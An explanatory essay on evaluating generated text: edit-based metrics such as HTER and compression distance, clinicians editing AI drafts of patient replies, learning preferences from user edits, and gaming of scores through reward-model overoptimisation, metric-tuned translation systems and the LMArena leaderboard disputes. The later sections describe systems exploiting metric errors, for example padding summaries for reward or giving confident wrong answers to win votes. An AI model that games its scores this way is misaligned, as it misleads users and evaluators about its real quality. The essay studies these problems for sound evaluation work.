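The researchers tested HTER on two systems' English translations of 100 Arabic sentences. Four native English speakers corrected the translations, with two working on each output. They couldn't read Arabic, so they used four reference translations and changed each output until it was fluent and meant the same as the references. The researchers coached the editors on which changes TER counts, and the editing tool showed a running count. One editor changed "the situation of the matter is linked to the dead bodies" to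 "the matter is linked to the condition of the dead bodies". The editor kept "dead" because it was a correct translation, even though the references had only "bodies".

Other editors then checked the corrected texts without seeing the outputs. They changed another 0.63 words per sentence, mostly to fix small slips the first editors had missed, such as wrong verb tenses.

TER, using the nearest of the four references, gave an edit rate of 49.6%, and HTER gave 33.5%. About a third of TER's edits therefore came from differences in wording that the editors saw no need to correct. In a pilot study with more experienced editors, the rate fell by half.

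HTER had a correlation of 0.63 with the average of two judges' scores, compared with 0.54 for TER with four references and 0.39 for TER with one. The two judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with each other. Averaging the judges' scores reduces noise, so it is fairer to compare that 0.48 with HTER's correlations with each judge separately, which were 0.51 and 0.58. With 200 translations, those figures are hard to distinguish from 0.48, but they suggest that counting corrections predicted one judge's scores about as well as the other judge's scores did.

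Correcting a sentence took three to seven minutes. At five minutes each, correcting 1,000 sentences would take 83 hours and cost $1,000 at Prolific's recommended rate, not including checks of the corrections. Collecting three one-minute judgements for each sentence would cost $600.

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues criticised the design of this experiment in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?* (2016). One of the two systems was among the best of its time and the other was among the weaker ones, which can inflate a correlation. However, Snover and colleagues had found no significant difference when they used only one system's outputs. Coaching the editors to minimise TER's edits also gave HTER an advantage over rival measures.

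Graham and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 131 systems and nine language pairs. Their editors had no coaching and didn't know what the corrections were for, and at least 15 crowd workers scored each translation. HTER correlated better with the crowd's scores (0.54 to 0.78) than plain TER did (0.04 to 0.51) in every language pair. BLEU did as well as HTER when it used the corrected texts, and significantly better in two language pairs, so most of the improvement comes from the corrected text and not from how a program counts the edits. However, the editors and the crowd workers both relied on a reference translation, so some of their agreement may come from its wording.

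### What the count leaves out

HTER still counts every edit equally, so two harmless grammatical slips score worse than one missing "not".

The number of edits can also be a poor measure of the work involved. A doctor may spend several minutes checking the patient's records before changing "15 mg" to "5 mg", which deletes one character. Deleting a closing paragraph of 60 words takes her a second and counts as 60 edits. If she prefers "but" to "however", she may make a dozen changes to a draft that had nothing wrong with it.

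Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, tried to deal with the large, easy changes. Their measure uses a method from file compression called Lempel–Ziv 77, which reads a text from left to right and divides it into phrases, each the longest stretch that has already occurred. The distance is the number of extra phrases needed when the edited text follows the draft:

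distance = phrases in (draft + edited text) − phrases in draft

If an editor swaps two long paragraphs, the edited text is made of two stretches of the draft, so the distance is about 2. The ordinary edit distance could be hundreds of characters. Cutting the last paragraph gives a distance of about one phrase, however long the paragraph was.

To test the measure, Devatine and Abraham had Claude 3 Sonnet answer 200 French accounting questions without specialist notes. Four accounting experts then each corrected all 200 answers using the notes, and the researchers timed each of the 800 corrections. The researchers also used older data from five professional translators, who had corrected 1,047 machine translations from English to Spanish.

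*MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test, based on timed logs of people revising a writing assistant's suggestions. It adds a new measure that gives more weight to factual corrections and changes of meaning than to surface changes. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with editing time. BLEU's sign is reversed because a higher BLEU score means fewer changes.

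| Measure | Accounting answers | Accounting answers, with the notes added to the draft | Translations (range over five translators) | Writing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression distance | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.55–0.73 | 0.58 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.55–0.73 | 0.59 |
| BLEU | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.28–0.37 | 0.50 |
| TER | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26–0.38 | not tested |
| Fang and colleagues' weighted distance | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.69 |

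Compression distance was clearly better only when the program treated the accounting notes as part of the draft. The experts had probably pasted passages from the notes, which takes little time and adds few phrases. In the other three columns, compression distance did about as well as the Levenshtein distance from the 1960s. The translators' software didn't support moving blocks of text, so compression distance had less room to do better on their edits. TER may have done poorly partly because it is a rate. Changing a tenth of a long answer takes longer than changing a tenth of a short one, but the TER is the same.

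The translators also spent much of their time thinking. Levenshtein distance had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.91 with the number of keys each translator pressed, but only 0.55 to 0.73 with the time they took. Counting the keystrokes a writing assistant saves, as in *Training-Free Token-Level Steering for LLM Personalized Co-Writing* (2026), therefore measures typing well but thinking much less well. Weighting the edits by difficulty seems to help, though no one but Fang and colleagues has tested their weights, and a correlation of 0.69 with editing time leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

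### Some people edit more than others

In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026), 117 teachers reviewed 1,349 pieces of AI-written feedback for students and sent 78% of them unchanged. Half of the teachers edited fewer than 6% of the pieces they saw, while the most active tenth edited about two thirds. A system whose drafts went to that tenth would look far worse than an identical system whose drafts went to the others. As with strict and lenient crowd workers, the remedy is to assign drafts at random or compare systems on drafts reviewed by the same person.

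The number of edits also depends on the editor's expertise. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors with doctorates made substantially more edits to AI-written abstracts than other authors did. An increase in edits could therefore mean worse drafts or more expert editors.

Instructions don't control the amount of editing very well. In *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), 25 experienced editors improved texts from ten language models. The guidelines recommended changing 20–40% of each text, but the editors changed 70% on average. They explained that rewriting a whole section could work better than repairing parts of it, and the core content usually stayed the same. Snover and colleagues had warned that editors with no reason to keep their changes small produce much higher HTER scores, which no longer measure how far the output is from an acceptable text. People editing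 at work also have no reason to keep their changes small, unless small changes are quicker.

### Replies to patients

Hospitals have some of the largest records of edited drafts, because patients send doctors many messages through online portals and software now drafts the replies. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes 146,681 sets, each containing a patient's message, an AI draft and the clinician's final reply, that Stanford's hospitals accumulated in about three months.

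A large edit distance between a draft and the reply doesn't always mean heavy editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world trials used the drafts infrequently and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. If a doctor ignores the draft and writes her own reply, comparing the two texts counts many edits that she never made. Records of which button she pressed, or of her typing, would distinguish this from heavy editing.

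In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated the editing by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently, so no one had to edit a draft. They used a language model to find sentences with matching content. With three small models that a hospital could run itself, only 7% of a draft's content matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 26% of what the clinician had written. Training the models on 144,000 past conversations raised the first figure to 15% but lowered the second to 16%.

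These low figures probably overstate the editing needed. A clinician who sees a reasonable draft may send it even though she would have written something else, so comparing drafts with an independent reply has the same problem as using a single reference. The untrained models' figures also imply that their drafts contained several times as much material as the replies, so much of the predicted editing would be deletion, though she would still have to read the text before deleting it. Timothy Burdick, a doctor on the research team, warns in Today's Hospitalist that changing 75% of a message may take more time and energy than writing it from scratch.

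Measured time savings have been small. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts cut clinicians' response time by about 20 seconds, though reviewing and editing might cancel out that gain. Time savings were inconsistent across the trials in the scoping review, although many clinicians felt the drafts had reduced their burden.

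Clinicians' estimates of editing effort may also reflect tone and completeness more than accuracy. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians judged drafts for 51 messages and expected drafts from two of the hospital's own systems to need less editing than drafts from Epic, a supplier of medical records software. The drafts differed most in completeness and empathy, and less in correctness.

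### Errors that nobody corrects

An edit count gives an unchanged draft a perfect score, but the reader may have missed what was wrong with it. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington. The doctors answered 18 simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors, either false statements or omissions that could harm the patient.

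epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. So in roughly three cases out of ten, a doctor must have edited the draft without fully correcting the error. All but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics, though 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

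The doctors may have been less careful than usual because no real patients were waiting for these replies, or more careful because they knew researchers would look at their work. But even a much lower rate would matter. A Mass General Brigham study found that 7% of drafts from GPT-4, now an old model, would have been unsafe to send unedited. If doctors sent 40% of those unsafe drafts unchanged, the edit count would rate 28 of every 1,000 drafts as perfect even though they were unsafe.

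This is a bias, so collecting more edits doesn't remove it. Suppose one system writes clumsy but accurate replies, and another writes polished ones that occasionally give the wrong dose. Doctors will tidy up the first system's sentences and send many of the second system's mistakes uncorrected, so the second system will have the lower edit count. The crowd workers who missed errors in confident texts would also have left those errors in if they had been editing.

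An evaluator can estimate how often readers miss errors by planting some in a simulation and measuring what share the readers correct. In live use, where planting errors would be dangerous, a second person can check a random sample of the drafts sent unedited against the patient's records. A very short time between opening and sending a draft also indicates that it wasn't properly checked, because nobody can check a 200-word message in five seconds.

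### Learning what a person wants from her edits

If edits show what someone dislikes, a writing assistant can use them to improve its next draft. In Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, the edit distance between each draft and its edited version is a cost, and the aim is to minimise the total over many drafts. They call this framework PRELUDE, and their method, CIPHER, works without retraining the language model:

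1. Find the past documents that are most similar to the new one, and look up the preferences inferred from them.
2. Write the new draft with those preferences in the prompt.
3. Let the user edit the draft, and compute the edit distance.
4. If the distance is more than trivial, ask the language model which preference would explain the edits, and store the answer for next time.

GPT-4 simulated the user in the main experiments, with hidden preferences such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and an informal tone for emails to friends. Over 200 drafts, CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. A version that knew the true preferences did better, reducing it by 86% and 94%. Seven people also compared CIPHER's summaries with those of the best rival method, and the majority vote favored CIPHER in 11 of 15 pairs.

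*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) reports several weaknesses in this set-up. The correlation between edit distance and how well the assistant had identified the user's preferences was below 0.5, partly because a language model can word the same content very differently between attempts. A draft that the user accepts has an edit distance of zero even if it satisfies only some of her preferences, so the assistant gets no signal to improve further. The draft also influences what the user writes, because she starts from its wording instead of her own.

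They instead had the user and the assistant write separately. This removed the draft's influence, but edit distance then matched the preferences even less well, because it again compared two independent texts. They replaced edit distance with an LLM judge that checks the assistant's text for each preference in turn.

An accepted draft may still need many edits, and the user may not make them all in her first round. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, simulated a thorough editor, who applies all her preferences to every draft, and a partial editor, who applies only a few at a time. They then trained a model on the edits in different ways. The table shows how much editing the model's summaries still needed, measured as edit distance divided by draft length. The editor in this test was always the thorough one.

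| How the model learned from the edits | Trained on the thorough editor | Trained on the partial editor |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation was almost useless with the partial editor, because the edited texts were still far from the target. Training on preferences made some use of the direction of the edits. Combining the two methods worked best for summaries, but for emails, training on preferences alone did as well or better. All the editors in this study were language models, which are more consistent than real people.

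### Comparing an edit with a choice

Every edit contains a pairwise judgement, since someone who changes a draft presumably prefers the new version. Misra and colleagues show that such pairs can fit the Bradley–Terry model. They assume that people are more likely to edit a worse text into a better one than the reverse, and that how much more likely depends on how much better the text is. A text's strength in the model is then the negative of the amount of editing it would still need, in suitable units.

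An edit also gives information that a choice doesn't. If the pharmacist picks the safe leaflet instruction over the dangerous one, we can't tell whether she objected to the meaning or the style, but if she inserts "not", both the problem and its solution are clear. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they liked and disliked and gave their reasons, and a model rewrote the disliked passages one by one. Training on these small steps worked better than training on ordinary choices between two outputs. People who edit their own messages also have a stake in the result, which hired judges usually don't.

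An editor sees only one draft, so she can't pick a better answer that begins quite differently, as she could in a pairwise comparison. A pairwise comparison also requires her to respond, whereas an unedited draft can mean that she liked it, didn't have time to edit it or didn't read it. In a pairwise study, the evaluator decides who compares which outputs, but people who edit drafts at work have usually chosen to use the tool, and they decide which drafts to keep.

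Evaluators can combine edit counts with preference judgements by showing new readers the draft and the edited version, unlabelled and in random order. If the readers choose the edited version nearly every time, the edits fixed something other people care about. If they choose it only half the time, the edits mostly reflect the editor's own taste, which is useful for a personal assistant but not for ranking systems.

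## Public votes and training towards a score

When developers train a writing assistant to reduce one person's edits, its drafts come to suit that person, as they should. But training can also raise a score by exploiting the metric's errors. If a metric overrates long answers, a system trained on it will write longer answers whether or not readers want them. A metric that ranks existing systems well can therefore rank poorly the systems that developers have chosen or trained using it. Researchers often call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

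Even without training, developers can exploit a metric by generating many outputs for each input and keeping the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N sampling. Suppose the quality of the outputs and the metric's errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, and the highest of 100 scores will typically be about 35 points above average. About half of that lead, or 18 points, comes from better quality, and the rest comes from the metric's error.

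Quality still improves in this example, but by less than the score. Quality can fall if the metric's worst errors are on unusual outputs, because a long enough search will find those outputs.

### ROUGE and preferences as targets

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared ROUGE with a model of human preferences as targets for systems that summarise Reddit posts. The systems were tiny by today's standards, but developers still use much the same method to train chatbots:

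1. Paid labellers see a post with two summaries and choose the better one.
2. The researchers train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each summary a number r, and the difference between two summaries' numbers gives the chance that people prefer one to the other, as in the Bradley–Terry model.
3. They train the summariser by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it by trial and error so that its summaries earn a higher reward.

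The reward in the third step includes a penalty for moving too far from the original system:

reward = r − β × ln(chance that the trained system writes this summary ÷ chance that the original system writes it)

If training makes a summary 100 times more likely, the penalty is 4.6β. A large β keeps the system close to the kinds of summary that the labellers compared, so it is less likely to drift towards summaries on which nobody has tested the reward model.

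Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers carefully and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

Labellers preferred the trained system's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. A system ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate the users' summaries, won 43% of the time. An edit count could not have shown the first result, because it measures distance from the references, which were the users' summaries. Some of the improvement came from length. For a larger version of the trained system, correcting for length lowered the win rate by about 5 points, to roughly 65%.

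The researchers then compared the two targets directly using best-of-N sampling. As N grew, the summaries with the highest ROUGE scores stopped improving sooner than those with the highest reward, and at a much lower quality. ROUGE had an advantage in this test because it compares each candidate with the user's own summary, while the reward model is given only the post and the candidate.

ROUGE also became less useful on systems that nobody had trained to raise it, so Goodhart's law can't explain the drop. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitating systems, but on only about 50% of those between summaries from the preference-trained system, the level expected by chance. The drop looks more like the problem that Novikova and colleagues found with restaurant descriptions, where word-matching metrics could identify bad sentences but could hardly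 distinguish good ones.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of systems against an early version of the preference model, with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, although the preference model predicted that they would keep improving. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

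Labellers made small edits that improved some summaries, and the larger of the final reward models scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, almost as often as other people preferred it (84.1%). When the edit had made the summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. A system trained on this model would therefore earn some reward just for adding words. When someone had swapped the roles of the people in a post, the model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time.

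### Translation systems tuned to a metric

Translation developers have trained systems on learned metrics such as COMET, or used the metrics to choose among candidate translations. This probably explains why COMET-22 agreed better with human judges in 2025 once WMT's organisers removed the systems that developers might have tuned. The remaining systems were mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The table compares COMET-22's system-level agreement with that of other metrics in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*.

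| Metric | With all systems | Without possibly tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

Sentinel-cand, the control that uses only the output, improved the most, although developers had little reason to train on it. Like COMET-22, it was trained on WMT's human scores. Its improvement suggests that the tuned systems produce text with features that usually earn high scores, whether or not the translation is accurate. Removing systems also changes which pairs the metrics rank, but that would probably have changed the results for chrF and BLEU too.

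The scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* show how much two kinds of metric can disagree about one system. For English to Czech, the learned metric xCOMET-XL gave 0.608 to Laniqo, a 9-billion-parameter system, and 0.574 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge based on GPT-4.1 gave Laniqo 69.9 points and Gemini 91.5. Tuning to learned metrics would produce this pattern, but so would an ordinary error in either metric, and the ranking doesn't identify which systems were tuned.

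The organisers averaged several kinds of metric to limit the effect of tuning. They warn that this only partly helps, because learned metrics tend to agree with one another and some teams had used the same type of LLM judge as a reward in training.

A cruder metric can be safer because nobody trains on it. Suppose System A deserves 80 points and System B deserves 75. A crude metric's score for each system is typically off by 3 points in either direction, so it ranks A first about 88% of the time. A learned metric is typically off by only 1 point and almost always ranks A first. Then B's developers train on the learned metric and gain 8 points on it without improving the translations. The learned metric now gives B about 83 points and A about 80, so it nearly always ranks B first. The crude metric still ranks A first about 88% of the time, because its errors don't depend on how B was trained.

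chrF would lose this advantage if developers started training on it. LOLS, the restaurant system whose training rewarded BLEU and ROUGE, may have been an early example of this. The WMT organisers advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric that played a part in training it.

### A leaderboard run on public votes

People's votes also produce a score that developers can train towards. The best-known public voting site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders later formed a company and renamed the site LMArena, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. In 2026 they shortened the name to Arena.

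A visitor to Arena types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models. She votes for one or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to the site's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, which uses a Bradley–Terry model. Visitors can vote as often as they like.

Arena describes its voters as enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) say in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the voters lean towards developers, which could mean too many puzzles and maths problems. They cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

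Volunteers have some advantages over paid workers. They earn nothing by rushing, and someone who has asked her own question knows what she wanted from the answer. But the site doesn't test their knowledge or tell them to check facts, and it can't give every voter the same control items, as a paid study can. Its questions are whichever ones visitors bring, not a balanced set, whereas a paid study of medical advice can recruit nurses and show them 500 typical questions.

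### The Llama 4 episode

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because they didn't find it that good, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The version on the leaderboard was an experimental variant that Meta had customised to appeal to voters, not the one it had released to the public.

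LMArena published more than 2,000 of the variant's contests, with the votes, and added the public version to the site. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said it was changing its rules and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The votes may well have been genuine, since the episode did not require fake voters. People preferred the variant's answers, but the ranking gave them little information about the model they could actually use.

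### Choosing the best of many private tests

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* described a less obvious way to rise in the rankings. Developers could test several unreleased variants on the site under code names, see the scores privately and release the best one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

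Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, for the same reason that best-of-N sampling does. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the difference between the identical copies' scores is ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the better of two noisy scores still gains from the noise. With this test's margins of about 21 points, the higher-scoring of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average.

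The two sides also disagree about how much developers gain from testing more variants. The paper's simulated gain is about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena points out that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between models, and puts the true gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. LMArena's figure is plausible if the variants are equally good. The highest of 50 scores would then typically be 2.25 standard errors above the average, so an 11-point gain implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is roughly what 3,000 votes should give.

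This kind of inflation shrinks as new votes arrive. If the released model collects another 3,000 votes and the site pools them with the old ones, an 11-point error falls to about 5.5. But new votes don't remove the advantage of a variant that voters actually prefer, and the two sides disagree about whether that advantage is a problem. In *Hello from LMArena*, the company says it is "a positive thing" when testing helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences. Singh and colleagues argue that tuning a model to this site's voters and questions is not the same as making it better in general.

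LMArena also rejects the charge of a secret policy. It says it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, let any developer submit as many variants as the site could handle, and helped Cohere test nine. In an earlier reply, quoted by Willison, it said it published a score only for the model a developer released. Under that rule, a developer cannot advertise one variant's score while releasing another, but can still release whichever variant scored best.

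### Who gets the data

Developers also learn from the site what voters ask and which answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of the contests, compared with at most 3.3% for models from Reka, a small start-up.

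LMArena replied that open models had 40.9% of the data, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, since the paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for other models with downloadable weights brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies tend to have several of these models.

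Having data from the site helps partly because prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the site. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from the site.

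| Share of training data from the site | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, did not improve. LMArena objects that an LLM judge chose the winners, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain public votes. MMLU is also a narrow check, since training on conversations might make a model more helpful without teaching it more facts.

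The company has since provided better evidence. *How to Post-Train Text-to-Image Models* (Arena, October 2026) reports training image generators on 5 million of the company's own votes, together with rewards for meeting written criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live image leaderboard. Real voters decided this ranking, though they were judging images rather than text, and the written criteria may explain some of the improvement.

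Retiring models can also distort a ranking. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. In one of their simulations, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% on another. When the researchers removed D before the second kind became common, the final ranking changed. A retired model's score comes from the questions people asked before it was retired, and that score still affects the scores of the models it faced.

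### The site in late 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy of 30 April 2026, adopts some of the critics' recommendations.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Developers receive the scores privately and can withdraw a variant |
| Limit the number of private variants | All developers can test several, if the site has capacity |
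| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | Arena may retire a model if, for example, newer or cheaper and better ones exist |
| Choose models for contests fairly | Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones can appear more often |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

If people voted on a model before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In 2025 it had planned to do this only for developers who tested more than ten variants at once. A developer who offers a model on Arena before its general release must also confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it isn't. These rules deal with the Llama 4 problem and with most of the inflation from lucky scores. Developers can still choose the variant that voters like best, and Arena still gives them conversations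 from the tests to help improve their models.

Arena also has a commercial interest in good relations with the developers it ranks, because it sells them evaluations. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, reports 10 million monthly visitors and 82 million votes by June. It also reports 700 million conversations, more than eight for every vote. Some of those conversations took place in a mode without voting, but the people who vote may still differ from those who don't.

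With so many votes, the scores have little noise left, but the differences between models are also small. In the ranking for 16–22 November 2026, reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth with 1511, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1488. On the usual chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, Carbon should win only about 53% of its contests with Fable and 56% of those with Kimi K3, so a person comparing two of the top 22 models would often prefer the lower-ranked model's answer.

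Newer models don't always score higher. Fable had the same rounded score as Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 6 points below Kimi K3. Either the improvements were in tasks that voters rarely try, or voters couldn't see them in a single exchange.

Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each score and offers the correction for length and style. It no longer relies on pairwise votes to rank agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software. Its agent leaderboard uses signals such as whether the task succeeded and whether the agent recovered from errors. This makes sense because a visitor can't judge an hour of programming by reading two final messages.

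*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well a model does in long, consequential tasks. It is hard to dispute that they don't measure performance in such tasks. But the claim about persuasiveness goes too far, since Compar:IA's raw vote ranking broadly matched a wide-ranging index of ability, although the match was loose enough that models could still have gained votes in other ways.

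### Copying the reference and pleasing the reader

A system can't copy a reference it hasn't seen, so training it to minimise edits teaches it to choose the wording closest, on average, to the likely references. Suppose translators are equally likely to write "Please close the door", "Please shut the door" or "Kindly close the door". The first averages 0.67 edits from the three possible references, and the others average 1. A system trained on edit distance should therefore always choose the first, although all three are correct. The training would also penalise dropping a "not" only as much as replacing "close" with "shut", because each is one edit.

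Votes don't require a system to match anyone's wording, so they can favour a summary that is better than the one a person wrote. But voters usually decide within moments of reading an answer. A user who asks whether she can take a medicine on an empty stomach, for example, votes before she takes it, and may prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one. Training on such votes makes confident answers more common, even when the model is wrong.

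Developers can detect the first problem by asking ordinary readers, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they showed labellers the summaries with the best ROUGE scores. Asking more of these readers won't reveal the second problem, because they will tend to make the same mistake, as Hosking and colleagues' workers did with the authoritative texts. A developer who trains on votes therefore needs specialists to check a random sample of the answers for accuracy.

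Those checks can become a target too. If the developer uses them to pick the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions, and each version's score has a standard error of 3 points, the chosen version's score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. To get an unbiased figure, the specialists would have to score that version again on new questions.
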